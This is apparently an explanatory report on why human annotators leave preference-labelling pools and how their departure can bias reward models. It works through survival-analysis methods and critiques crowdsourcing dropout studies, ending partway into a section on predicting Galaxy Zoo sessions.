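# Annotator attrition in human-feedback pools: predicting who leaves and what it does to the reward model

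## Preference labels, annotator pools and how leaving is measured

Annotator attrition is the loss, over time, of the people an AI developer pays to judge a language model's answers. Developers use these judgments to build a reward model, which scores any answer, and then use the scores to train another model. An annotator pool is the set of people who supply judgments to a project over a given period. Some people leave the pool after an afternoon and others after a year, the developer dismisses a few, and recruits replace them.

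Attrition raises two questions. The first is whether anyone can predict who will leave. Researchers have built models that predict when crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay or as volunteers, will stop, and those models might also work for preference labelling. The second is whether attrition biases the feedback, so that the scores come to reflect the tastes of the people who stayed.

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how long annotators stay in a preference-labelling pool, so most of the evidence has to come from related work. Secrecy is probably part of the reason for this gap. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes collecting this data as among the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released fully open human preference data together with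 the methods used to collect it.

### From a comparison to a score

An annotator makes a preference label by reading a prompt and two answers, then marking the better one. Rating scales vary in detail. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in its early work, has no tie option. Developers usually reduce each judgment to one chosen and one rejected answer, so little of this detail reaches the reward model. The label is also purely relative, so the chosen answer may be wrong, just less wrong than the rejected one.

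Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect labels on outputs from the model they are training, or a close relative, so annotators may be judging a different model in the last week of a project than in the first. Annotators' own preferences also drift during and after labelling, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*. A shift in the labels alone is therefore weak evidence that the pool's membership has changed.

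The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It starts by giving each answer a positive strength p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b at p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)). Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so the next step writes each strength as the exponential of a score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) then gives

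P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose answer a has a score of 2 and answer b a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that an annotator prefers a is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5.

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the training rule from this formula. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose a and 1.31 if the annotator chose b. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all labels, which widens the gap in favour of a when most annotators chose a and narrows or reverses it otherwise. Developers typically make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

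The formula contains no term for the annotator. If 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 of them prefer a, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(73/27), or about 1. If 40 of those 73 then leave and nobody else does, 33 of the remaining 60 prefer a, and the best-fitting difference drops to 0.2. If the 40 had instead come from both groups in proportion to their size, the difference would have stayed at about 1, with a little more noise. Statisticians call this kind of loss ignorable. Which case a real pool resembles depends on who leaves and why, and "leaving" can mean several different things.

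### Five events that go by the name of dropout

Workers may abandon a task, end a session, quit a platform, be removed by the buyer, or stop because the project is over. Papers on crowd work have used "dropout", "abandonment" and "disengagement" loosely for these events, and the figures they report differ enormously.

Task abandonment is the most frequent form of leaving. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, define it as previewing or beginning a task and deciding not to complete it, which they distinguish from dropping out of a batch of tasks. In their study, workers on the platform Figure Eight judged how relevant documents were to searches. 1,157 workers completed tasks, while 4,104 started and abandoned them. The ratio of abandonments to completions was higher in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on using crowds against misinformation.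 Of its 2,742 workers, 11 percent completed the task, 75 percent abandoned it and 14 percent failed at least one quality check. Nearly all of those who abandoned it did so at the first statement they had to judge.

Both studies measured abandoned tasks rather than exit from the pool, and neither concerned preference labels. A worker who abandons one task can pick up another a minute later. The buyer never receives the abandoned work, so abandonment affects whose work enters the data set. That could still bias the labels, but the remedy would be to change the task's design and pay, and predicting who will quit next month would not help.

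Leaving is also commonly measured as the end of a session. In *Why Stop Now?*, Mao, Kamar and Horvitz (2013) studied Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify pictures of galaxies. They counted a break of more than 5 minutes as the end of an uninterrupted session and a break of more than 30 minutes as the end of a longer, aggregate session. By the 5-minute definition, 41 percent of volunteers started again within half an hour. Many others came back at about the same time the next day. For their prediction experiments, the researchers also excluded anyone with fewer than ten uninterrupted sessions. This is sensible for learning a person's working habits, but it removes the volunteers who tried the project once or twice and never returned, and a study of exit would need them.

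Exit is an annotator's own decision to stop for good. Workers on an open platform don't have to announce it, so researchers infer it from inactivity, and the result depends on the rule they use. Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Dropout Prediction in Crowdsourcing Markets*, analysed 13,114 contests held over 20 months on Flightfox, a site where workers competed to find the best travel itinerary. The paper first defines a dropout as a worker whose final inter-arrival gap (the time between two successive pieces of work) exceeds a threshold. Taken literally, this identifies people who stopped for a while and then came back, because the final gap lies between a worker's last two contests. The analysis instead counts a worker as a dropout if they took part during the first two thirds of the record but not the last third. By that rule, 724 of the 1,067 workers dropped out. The rule misses workers who quit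 after entering a contest early in the last third, and it wrongly includes any who returned after the data ended.

A measure of exit must also specify what the worker has left. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) estimated a half-life of 12 to 18 months for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large general marketplace for small tasks, meaning that half of a group of workers leaves in that time. Arrivals roughly balanced departures, so the total number of workers looked stable while the people changed. The marketplace half-life does not give the length of stay in any single pool, because a worker can leave one buyer's project and stay on the marketplace for years.

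The buyer decides whether to remove an annotator. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowd-work platforms usually do this. Workers first take a quiz of control questions, whose answers the buyer already knows, and those who pass then get more control questions hidden among the real ones. If a worker does badly on the hidden questions, the platform typically deletes all of that worker's submissions and has other workers redo them. Removal may therefore erase all of an annotator's labels, while the labels of an annotator who exits stay in the data. Many preference comparisons have no known right answer, so a buyer that treats its own choice as correct may remove people for unusual taste as well as for carelessness.

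Work also stops for all annotators when a project's contract ends, including those who would have continued. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as having a delivery period of about six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches and the early batches used largely for calibration.

A model that predicts one of these events well may be useless for another. If a volunteer works 50 sessions and then quits, the history contains 50 session ends but only one exit, so using a perfect predictor of session ends to predict exits would give 49 false alarms. The causes also differ, and can even have opposite effects. Mao and colleagues gave their model information such as the time of day and how the current session compared with the person's usual ones. Someone who always works from eight to nine in the evening has very predictable session ends, but may be among the least likely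 to quit the project. Removal depends on the buyer's threshold, and the end of a project depends on a date in a contract, neither of which can be inferred from an annotator's habits.

### Measuring time until exit

The statistical methods for studying time until an event come mainly from medicine, where the event is usually death or relapse. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) define the two central quantities in *Survival Analysis Part I*. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a person has not yet had the event by time t. The hazard at time t is the rate at which the event occurs at that moment among people who have not yet had it. For annotators, S(10 weeks) = 0.6 means that 60 percent of those who joined are still active ten weeks later, and the hazard at ten weeks is the rate at which that 60 percent are leaving at that point.

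If the hazard is constant at h per month, the half-life is 0.693/h months. A half-life of 12 to 18 months therefore corresponds to a hazard of roughly 4 to 6 percent a month, and a pool with that hazard would lose 5 to 8 percent of its workers over a six-week contract. This is only an illustration, because the half-life comes from a general marketplace and a constant hazard is a strong assumption. If many people try the work briefly and leave, the hazard is high at first and falls later, and a new pool will shrink faster than the half-life suggests.

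Survival data differ from other data because of censoring, which occurs when observation ends before the person has left. Clark and colleagues list three causes, each of which has a counterpart in a labelling pool. The study may close while the person is still participating, as when a contract ends with annotators still at work. The researchers may lose track of someone, for instance because a vendor moves an annotator to another client whose records they cannot see. Or a different event, such as removal from the pool, may make further observation impossible. In all three cases the analyst knows only that the person stayed at least until observation ended.

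The standard way to use such incomplete records is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. For example, suppose six annotators join a project in the same week. Three exit, in weeks 2, 5 and 9. Another is last observed in week 4, still active, and the other two are still active when observation stops in week 12. At each exit, the method divides the number who stay by the number under observation just before it, then multiplies a running product by the result.

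| Week of exit | Under observation just before | Exits | Share who stay | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.417 |

Between weeks 2 and 5 the number under observation falls by two, because one annotator exited and another was lost to follow-up in week 4. The second annotator counts among the six in week 2 and is then removed from the count without lowering the survival curve. A cruder method treats every censored person as a stayer, which gives three exits out of six and a survival estimate of 0.5. It assumes that an annotator last seen in week 4 was still working in week 12. Leaving that annotator out gives two stayers out of five, or 0.4, but discards four weeks of observation. With six people none of these figures is precise, since a single exit moves the curve by about 0.2, but the crude method would still overestimate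 survival with six thousand.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that people whom the analyst loses track of are as likely to have the event later as those who remain under observation. This is plausible if the vendor moved the week-4 annotator to another client because that client needed someone. If the annotator asked for the move out of boredom with the work, the assumption fails, and 0.417 is probably too high.

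### When removal gets in the way of exit

If the buyer removed the week-4 annotator, exit and removal are competing risks, meaning that each prevents the other. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) shows with cancer data why an analyst should not treat a competing event as ordinary censoring, and gives a two-step calculation to use instead.

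The first step is to calculate the probability of still being in the pool, counting both exit and removal as losses. For the six annotators, this falls to 5/6 after week 2, 4/6 after week 4, 3/6 after week 5 and 2/6 after week 9. The second step is to multiply, for each exit, the share of remaining annotators who exit by the probability of having lasted until then: 1/6 × 1 in week 2, 1/4 × 4/6 in week 5 and 1/3 × 3/6 in week 9. Each product equals 1/6, and their sum, 0.5, is the probability of exit by week 12. The probability of removal is 1/6, and the remaining third of the annotators are still in the pool.

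The Kaplan-Meier table, by contrast, implies that 1 − 0.417, or 58 percent, quit. This figure estimates how many annotators would have quit if the buyer had removed nobody, assuming that removed annotators would otherwise have quit at the same rate as the rest. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that this kind of independence cannot be tested, because nobody observes what would have happened after the competing event. The assumption looks doubtful for annotators, since a person who fails hidden control questions may already be tired of the work. A buyer who wants to know how many people will quit should use 0.5.

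Giving each event its own hazard also helps. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes these cause-specific hazards as momentary forces that draw a person out of the starting state. A rise in pay might lower the hazard of exit without changing the hazard of removal, and a single hazard for "dropout" would obscure that difference.

### Predicting exit for individuals

A survival curve describes a group, so to predict which individuals will leave, the analyst has to relate the hazard to each person's records, such as earnings, hours or a losing streak (several contests in a row without a win). In *Survival prediction models*, Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) compare the main ways of doing this on medical data.

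In the Cox model, the hazard is h(t) = h0(t) × exp(βX), where h0(t) is a baseline hazard that may take any shape over time, X stands for the annotator's characteristics, and β for their estimated weights. If X is 1 for annotators whose first batch the buyer sent back and 0 for the others, a β of 0.69 means that the first group's hazard is twice as high. If 80 percent of the others are still active after six weeks, the model implies 0.8 squared, or 64 percent, for the first group. The model's main weakness is that this ratio of hazards is the same at every point in time, while a returned first batch may well matter a great deal in week two and hardly at all in month six.

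The discrete-time model cuts the record into intervals and asks, for every interval that a person begins, whether the event happens before it ends. Applied week by week to the six annotators above, it turns their histories into 44 rows of data: 2, 5 and 9 rows for the three who exit, 4 for the one last observed in week 4, and 12 each for the two who remain. Three of the rows contain an exit and the other 41 do not. An ordinary logistic regression can then estimate the hazard λ in each interval j through

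log(λ / (1 − λ)) = α(j) + βX

in which α(j) sets the baseline for the interval. Censoring needs no special treatment, because a person simply stops contributing rows. If the analyst leaves X out and divides the exits in each week by the people still under observation, the result is the Kaplan-Meier curve again, as *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods*, an analysis of a cancer trial, explains. As the intervals get shorter the logistic model approaches the Cox model.

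The discrete-time version suits a labelling pool for several practical reasons. Vendors deliver in weekly batches, so weeks are a natural unit of time. Many annotators may stop in the same week, and the Cox model handles such ties only by approximation. Each row can hold the current value of a changing variable, such as the length of a losing streak. Any method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome can replace the logistic regression. Suresh and colleagues found that some discrete-time models predicted better than the Cox model, though the best model varied with the data set.

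Researchers often judge such predictions by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who left had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who stayed. Suppose a model gives two leavers risks of 0.6 and 0.3, and three stayers risks of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The leaver has the higher risk in five of the six possible leaver-stayer pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every leaver above every stayer gives 1.

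The AUC is more informative than the share of correct predictions when one outcome is much more common than the other. By Bhattacharyya's count, 68 percent of Flightfox workers dropped out, so a rule that predicted everyone would drop out would be right 68 percent of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5. However, the AUC measures only how well a model ranks workers by risk. If the model in the example had divided every risk by ten, its AUC would still be 0.83, but a manager who used those risks to decide how many replacements to hire would hire far too few.

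## Platform records of who leaves and how fast

Workers on Flightfox competed for every job and the site recorded who won, so its records look like a good place to search for warning signs of exit. Bhattacharyya argues from these records that workers who repeatedly fail to win lose interest and may drop out, but the analysis does not establish this. If the claim were true and carried over to other kinds of work, the manager of an annotator pool could watch for people with poor results and expect them to leave. Anyone who studied a labelling pool in the same way would run into the same problems as this analysis.

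### Success and dropout on Flightfox

The 724 dropouts are the workers who were active in the first two thirds of the record but not the last third. Bhattacharyya calculated each dropout's success rate (contests won divided by contests entered) and sorted them into ten bands. The table below merges some of these bands.

| Success rate (%) | Dropouts | Share of all dropouts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 366 | 51 |
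| 10–40 | 177 | 24 |
| 40–50 | 78 | 11 |
| 50–90 | 39 | 5 |
| 90–100 | 64 | 9 |

Bhattacharyya reports a correlation of −0.73 between the number of dropouts in each success-rate band and the band's average success rate, and concludes that less successful workers are more inclined to drop out. But the paper gives no such figures for workers who stayed, so we can't calculate the dropout rate in each band. Suppose 500 workers had success rates below 10 percent and 70 had rates above 90 percent. The dropout rate would then be 73 percent in the lowest band and 91 percent in the highest, contrary to Bhattacharyya's conclusion, but the correlation would still be −0.73. Most people lose in a contest with many entrants and one winner, so we would expect many unsuccessful dropouts even if success did not affect who left.

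The −0.73 figure also omits the highest band, 64 workers whom Bhattacharyya excluded because they had entered at most seven contests. Recalculating from the original bands gives −0.73 without them and about −0.63 with them, although Bhattacharyya states that including them leaves the coefficient unchanged.

A worker who leaves after one contest has a success rate of either 0 or 100 percent, and one who leaves after two can only have 0, 50 or 100. The dropouts seem to cluster at these values. The average in the lowest band is 0.15 percent, so almost nobody in it had ever won, and the average in the 40–50 band is 48.97 percent, so most of those workers had probably won exactly half their contests. Leaving early therefore produces extreme success rates, whatever the reason for leaving, so comparing dropouts by success rate partly sorts them by how briefly they stayed.

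Bhattacharyya next trained two simple kinds of classifier to tell dropouts from other workers. The nearest-neighbour method finds the one or three workers whose records most resemble a given worker's and predicts whatever most of them did. The Bayes classifier estimates how common a worker's record is among dropouts and stayers, and picks the more probable group. Accuracy ranged from 66 to 79 percent, depending on the method and how much of the data went into training.

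Guessing "dropout" for every worker would be right 68 percent of the time. The nearest-neighbour method with a single neighbour is no better, at 66 to 69 percent. The Bayes classifier is more accurate, at 74 to 79 percent, but the fair baseline may be higher than 68 percent because workers who first appeared in the last third of the record could not count as dropouts. If 100 of the 1,067 workers appeared that late, the guess would be right for 724 of the other 967, or 75 percent. The 79 percent result also comes from a split that left only about 107 workers for testing, and a single split of that size has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way.

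Information about the future may also have leaked into the predictions. Bhattacharyya first counted each worker's contests and wins over the whole 20 months. If the classifiers used those counts, the totals for stayers included contests from the last third of the record, which also determined who was a stayer.

The classifiers used three features: the number of contests entered, the number won and the success rate. These overlap a great deal, since the first two have a correlation of 0.88 and the third is their ratio. None of them measures losing streaks or the time between arrivals, although the abstract attributes dropout to successive failures and mentions the workers' arrival pattern. For example, if two workers each enter 12 contests, and one wins only the first three while the other wins only the last three, their current losing streaks are nine and zero but all three features are identical.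 The study therefore did not test whether losing streaks help predict dropout.

The classifiers predict whether a worker will quit but not when, as a survival analysis would. A worker who quit in the second week has the same label as one who quit after a year, so a manager couldn't use even an accurate model of this kind to estimate how many annotators will remain in six weeks.

### Losing and leaving in other contests

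*Crowdsourcing and Knowledge Sharing* (Yang, Adamic and Ackerman, 2008) studied Taskcn, a Chinese site where a client offers a reward for a piece of work such as a logo, and many people submit finished designs to compete for it. Between June 2006 and December 2007, 185,429 people took part in at least one of 3,112 completed tasks, and only 3.2 percent of them ever won.

Yang and colleagues compared 2,307 people who won on their first attempt with 169,456 who lost. They fitted a Cox model that measures time in attempts, so the hazard is the chance of stopping after each submission. The first-attempt winners were 19 percent less likely to stop after each later attempt, and they made 4.4 submissions on average, compared with 3.2 for the first-attempt losers. For people whose first win came on their third attempt, the reduction was 12 percent.

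This comparison includes both people who continued and people who stopped, so it is much stronger evidence than the Flightfox correlation that losing is associated with leaving. It is weaker evidence that losing makes people leave, because winners and losers differed in other ways. The number of competitors is the best single predictor of whether someone wins on Taskcn, and the people who eventually won five or more times chose less crowded tasks from their first attempt onwards. People who look for winnable tasks may also be more committed to the site. A few tasks also promised a small payment to everyone who took part, so some first wins may have depended more on the type of task than on the quality of the work.

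The result of a person's first contest is also of little use for predicting whether they will leave, because nearly 99 percent of people lost theirs. Losing streaks are also common on the site. Even the 231 people with five or more wins made an average of 5.3 submissions between wins (the median was 2), so an alarm triggered by five straight losses would regularly flag the site's most successful users.

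Many people also leave before they have much of a record. In the year to May 2007, 66,182 people made between one and three submissions and then made none for the rest of the period studied. They were more than a third of everyone who ever submitted anything. The share among people who joined in that first year must be higher, because the total includes people who joined after May 2007 and so could not be among the 66,182. A model that needs a run of ten jobs to estimate a losing streak or a typical gap would miss all of these departures. To predict them, it would have to use data available at registration and after the first piece of work.

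*What Sustains Individuals' Participation in Crowdsourcing Contests?* (Wang, Javadi Khasraghi and Schneider, 2019) examines inter-arrival gaps, which Bhattacharyya defined but did not use as a predictor. It uses records of 875 users and 23 contests between April 2015 and August 2016 from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and measures the number of days between one contest and the same person's next. People whose team had ranked badly took longer to return. The gap was also longer when the next contest lasted longer or had more competitors, and shorter when the prize was larger. Neither the number of team members in the previous contest nor the votes a user had received for sharing code made a detectable difference.

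Everyone in the sample had entered at least two contests, so people who did badly in their first contest and never came back are missing. Their last gap is censored, and the analysis leaves out censored gaps. Among Kaggle entrants who do return, a poor ranking goes with a slower return. A lengthening gap may be an early stage of exit, but testing this requires records that include people who never came back.

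In the Kaggle data, gaps also grew with tenure, by roughly 8 percent for each extra year since registration. Wang and colleagues suggest that experienced users become choosier about which contests to enter. A rule that flags anyone whose gaps are getting longer could therefore flag the most established members of a pool.

The same event can also affect different people in opposite ways. *Online Community's Recognition and Continued Participation in Idea Competitions* (Hsieh, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied survival analysis (also called event-history analysis) to a platform for design contests. Recognition from other members raised the rate of continued participation among designers who had yet to win, but the effect increasingly turned negative among those who had won. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl et al.) examined members who sabotaged close competitors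 when evaluating their entries. Low-skill targets became less likely to enter future contests, while high-skill targets became more likely to. A model with a single coefficient for "received a bad rating" would average the two responses and might show no effect.

None of these studies concerns preference labelling. Preference annotators don't normally compete, and they usually earn money per label or hour, so they have no losing streaks like those on Taskcn. The closest equivalents are probably a batch that the buyer sends back, a low score for agreement with other annotators, or a failed qualification test for a new project. These events could well raise the hazard of exit, but contest records cannot show whether they do. An analyst with a vendor's records could measure time in pieces of work, as Yang and colleagues did, and allow the effect of a returned batch to depend on the annotator's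 earlier record.

### Estimating departures from Mechanical Turk

Contest sites keep a complete list of entries, but only Amazon has the full record for Mechanical Turk. Difallah and colleagues therefore had to estimate departures without it. They posted a 30-second demographic survey every 15 minutes, paid 5 cents for each response, and allowed each worker to respond once every 30 days. Over 28 months they collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers.

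They analysed these responses with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches a second sample. If a fifth of the second sample is marked, the first sample was probably about a fifth of the population. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered the survey. In June there were 2,828 responses, 593 of them (21 percent) from workers who had also answered in April. Dividing 2,812 by 21 percent gives a population of about 13,400.

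The calculation assumes that nobody left between April and June. Difallah and colleagues found that the estimated population grew as the two samples got further apart in time, even when the later sample stayed the same. Departures would produce this pattern, because when marked workers leave, fewer of them turn up in the second sample, and a smaller overlap raises the estimate.

To correct for this, the researchers assumed that the probability of still being on the platform after t days is S(t) = exp(−λt), with the same λ for every worker and at every time. If n1 workers answer in the first sample, n1 × exp(−λt) of them should remain when the second is taken. With a second sample of n2 workers from a population of N, the expected overlap is

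m = exp(−λt) × n1 × n2 / N

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log(n1 × n2 / m) = log N + λt

Everything on the left-hand side is known, so a regression over many pairs of samples can estimate λ from how steeply that side rises with the time between samples. The estimated half-life was 404 days, so λ is 0.693/404, or about 0.0017 a day. At this rate, 95 percent of workers remain after 30 days and 53 percent after a year. For the April and June samples, about 61 days apart, the correction factor is 0.90, which lowers the population estimate from 13,400 to about 12,100.

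The half-life barely reflects people who leave quickly, because Difallah and colleagues compared samples that began more than 60 days apart. If a fifth of the April workers had quit within a week, the overlap with every later sample would be a fifth smaller. In the regression, this would raise the estimate of N and leave λ unchanged. A half-life of more than a year is therefore compatible with the pattern on Taskcn, where many people disappear after a few attempts.

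A second limitation may instead make 404 days an underestimate of the true half-life on the platform. The researchers observed only responses to their own survey, so they couldn't distinguish people who left Mechanical Turk from people who answered the survey a few times, got bored with it and kept doing other tasks there for years.

### Telling silence from exit

The model above treats all workers as equally likely to answer the survey. With about 3,000 respondents a month from a population of 12,000, each worker would have a 25 percent chance of appearing in any month and would typically appear about seven times in 28 months. Far more workers appeared only once than the model predicts, and a few appeared in almost every month.

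Difallah and colleagues therefore let the probability of taking part vary between workers according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The best fit had parameters 0.29 and 20.9, which give a mean of 0.29/(0.29 + 20.9), or about 1.4 percent a month. Most workers fall below the mean, and a small minority are far above it. A worker drawn from this distribution has a 78 percent chance of appearing in none of the 28 monthly samples. The 39,461 workers who appeared would then be 22 percent of the total, which implies about 178,800 workers over the whole period. A different method gave a lower bound of 97,579.

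Unequal participation distorts the half-life estimate less than the population estimate. Very active workers are likely to appear in both samples, which increases the overlap by a factor of about 4.2 for the fitted distribution. If active and inactive workers leave at the same rate, this factor is the same whether the samples are three months or two years apart, so it changes the estimate of N but not of λ. If active workers stay longer, the estimated half-life mainly describes them, because they make up most of the overlap. Difallah and colleagues also tried a model that let three groups of workers differ in both activity and survival, and it gave a similar survival probability.

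The consequences are more serious for individuals, because a rarely active worker who is still on the platform looks much like one who has left. Suppose workers leave at 5 percent a month, which is close to the estimated rate, and someone answers the survey once and then not at all for six months. Based on the departure rate alone, the chance that this worker has left is 26 percent. The silence should raise that figure more if the worker normally takes part often than if they rarely do.

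| Chance of taking part in a month | Chance of six silent months if the worker stays | Chance that a worker silent for six months has left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 89% |
| 25% | 18% | 54% |
| 1.4% | 92% | 27% |

In the middle row, the chance of staying for six months and being silent throughout is 0.95⁶ × 0.75⁶, or 0.13. The chance of leaving within the six months, and being silent until then, is 0.15. Departures therefore account for 0.15/0.28, or 54 percent, of the silent cases. For a worker with the average participation rate, six months of silence raises the probability of exit by one percentage point.

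This problem also affects the Flightfox labels. If activity was steady, the last third of the record lasted about 6.7 months. Someone who entered contests at random, once a year on average, would have a 57 percent chance of entering none in that time and would then be counted as a dropout without having left. Some of the 724 dropouts may therefore be infrequent participants. A classifier that uses the number of contests entered could do well by recognising these participants, even if it could not predict exit.

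Errors of this kind can fall unevenly across groups. Difallah and colleagues found that the odds of taking part in the survey were 1.46 times higher for workers in India. They estimate that these workers made up 10 to 14 percent of the platform but gave 16 percent of responses. If workers elsewhere take part 1.4 percent of the time, workers in India would take part 2 percent of the time. A rule that counts a year without a response as exit would then wrongly label as gone 85 percent of workers still active outside India, but only 79 percent of those in India. The rule would create an apparent difference in attrition between countries even if there were no real one. The survey team detected no relationship between participation and gender, household income or household size, and only small ones with age and with being divorced.

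A better rule compares each person's silence with that person's usual gap between jobs. If jobs arrive at random with an average gap of g days, any given gap has about a 5 percent chance of exceeding 3g while the person is still active. A threshold of 3g would be three days for someone who labels daily and three months for someone who labels monthly. The rule needs enough history to estimate g, and people who did only one job have no gaps to measure. A labelling vendor can interpret silences better than outside researchers can, because it knows when it offered work. Six weeks without a label is weak evidence that an annotator has left if the vendor had no batches available, but much stronger evidence if the annotator ignored ten invitations.

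### Country, reputation and other sources of income

If some groups leave faster than others, the make-up of a pool changes without anyone intending it. Kanat, Hong and Raghu (2018), in *Surviving in Global Online Labor Markets for IT Services*, studied 40,874 IT freelancers in an online labour market between 2006 and 2010 and found that those from developing countries stayed in the market longer, especially when they had shown their quality through a good reputation.

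This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one characteristic depends on another. In a survival model it takes the form

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(β1C + β2R + β3CR)

where C is 1 for a freelancer from a developing country and 0 otherwise, and R measures reputation. A negative β3 means that reputation lowers the hazard more for freelancers from developing countries. A model without this term would understate the difference in hazard between countries among people with good reputations and overstate it among people with poor ones.

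Earlier research had mostly found that freelancers from developed countries had an advantage, because clients expected better work from them. Kanat and colleagues found that these freelancers were less likely to stay in the market, so the workers clients prefer evidently aren't always the ones who stay. One plausible reason is that online pay is worth more to people whose local wages are lower.

Even moderate differences in hazard change a pool's makeup over time. Suppose a pool starts with equal numbers from two countries, and its members leave at 4 percent a month in one and 8 percent in the other. If nobody replaces them, the first country's share grows from 50 percent to 56 percent after six months and about 62 percent after a year. This change affects a reward model only if annotators from the two countries would label differently, which the freelancer data cannot show.

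Local job markets may matter too. Laitenberger, Viete and colleagues (2018), in *Unemployment and Online Labor*, studied US workers on Microworkers, a platform where most tasks take between a few seconds and 20 minutes. They divided the country into 657 commuting zones and followed each for 20 quarters, from 2011 to 2015. To separate the effect of lost jobs from other local changes, they predicted each zone's unemployment from its mix of industries and how those industries fared in the rest of the country.

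A rise of one percentage point in unemployment increased new registrations by about 11 percent, but the number of active users who had registered in an earlier quarter did not rise significantly. Laitenberger and colleagues infer that retention was very low. Newcomers who keep working count as existing users from the next quarter, so if they had stayed, persistently high unemployment should have increased the number of existing users as well.

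This evidence is indirect and rather weak. The researchers had only totals for each zone, not records of individuals, so they could not calculate what share of newcomers was still active after a month or a year. The estimated effect on existing users was also positive, at about 8 percent for each percentage point of unemployment, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −3 to 20 percent. The data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as the effect on registrations. Laitenberger and colleagues note the contrast with the longer half-lives on Mechanical Turk and call for research into the reasons.

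The study gives vendors reason to worry that people who join because they have lost a job may leave when they find another, and that nothing in their labelling history would predict it. If many annotators joined a pool during a recession, they could become more likely to leave during the recovery, even if the work and pay stayed the same.

### Predicting exit without explaining it

Analysts can use platform records to predict which annotators tend to leave, and can check those predictions against what happens later. This is enough for deciding how many replacements to recruit, but not for deciding how to keep people, because something that predicts leaving may not cause it. For example, an annotator who is losing interest may put in less effort, get worse results and then quit. The poor results would predict the departure even though improving them would not have prevented it.

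A natural experiment on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, shows how much this can matter. Codeforces rates users on their past contests and colours each user's name by rating group. On 1 October 2015 the site redrew the groups overnight. Of 14,060 active users, 7,874 moved to a lower group even though their performance had not changed. *Falling from Digital Grace* (Deodhar, Babar and Burtch, 2019) compared each user's activity in the last contest before the change with their activity in the first one after it, and used the users who had kept their colour to estimate what would have happened without the change.

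Losing status led users to submit about 70 percent more solutions. The contests are voluntary and unpaid, so people could easily have quit, but many evidently tried to regain their old rank. When Deodhar and colleagues looked at ordinary losses of status, which follow from a user's own results, submissions rose by only 2.3 percent. They attribute the gap to the confusion described above, because an ordinary fall in rank often reflects declining interest, which hides most of the fall's motivating effect.

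The 70 percent figure comes from a method that can use only people who submitted something in at least one of the two contests, about 3,400 of the 14,060. Across all users, the estimated increase in the chance of taking part was only 1.6 percentage points and was not significant at the 5 percent level. The experiment covers a single contest after the change, so some users may have tried hard once and then left. The regrouping also affected ranks above a certain level, so the comparison group probably contained many lower-rated users, who might have responded differently to the second contest anyway. Even so, the experiment gives no sign that a sudden loss of status drives people away in the short run. A manager who hides bad scores from annotators because ordinary records show people leaving after a setback might gain nothing or even remove a source of motivation.

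A poor result can also depend on who else took part. *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, a study of programming contests on Topcoder, found that performance fell by 20 percent on average when contestants faced opponents of higher ability. The drop was larger for women and for more experienced participants. The study did not measure whether contestants left, but it implies that a losing streak depends on at least two things, a person's own effort and the strength of their opponents, which could be related to leaving in quite different ways.

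Platform records may not capture some of the most important causes of attrition. *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?* combined survival models with surveys of established open-source contributors who had stopped contributing. They most often cited a transition, such as changing jobs or leaving academia. Open-source contributors differ from paid annotators, but annotators also change jobs, and a labelling platform's logs would contain only the date of the last label. A vendor would have to ask annotators why they leave, and run randomized experiments to find out whether higher pay or different feedback would keep them.

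## Models that predict stopping, and experiments that acted on them

Researchers have tried to keep crowd workers from leaving by sending them messages or changing their pay. The messages relied on a model that Mao and colleagues built to predict when volunteers would stop classifying pictures of galaxies on Galaxy Zoo. None of these studies involved preference labelling, and most measured stopping over minutes, so they provide only indirect evidence about exit over months.

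### Predicting the end of a Galaxy Zoo session

In the first version of Galaxy Zoo, a volunteer looked at a picture and pressed one of six buttons. The records contain 34 million votes by 100,000 people on 886,000 galaxies, and a vote took 9 seconds on average. Mao and colleagues turned each completed task into a data point that combined information about the volunteer up to that moment with a yes-or-no label for whether the session was about to end.

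The label depends on whether a stop means the end of an uninterrupted session (a break of more than 5 minutes) or of an aggregate session (a break of more than 30 minutes). Uninterrupted sessions averaged 81 tasks and about 12 minutes, while aggregate sessions averaged 135 tasks and 27 minutes.

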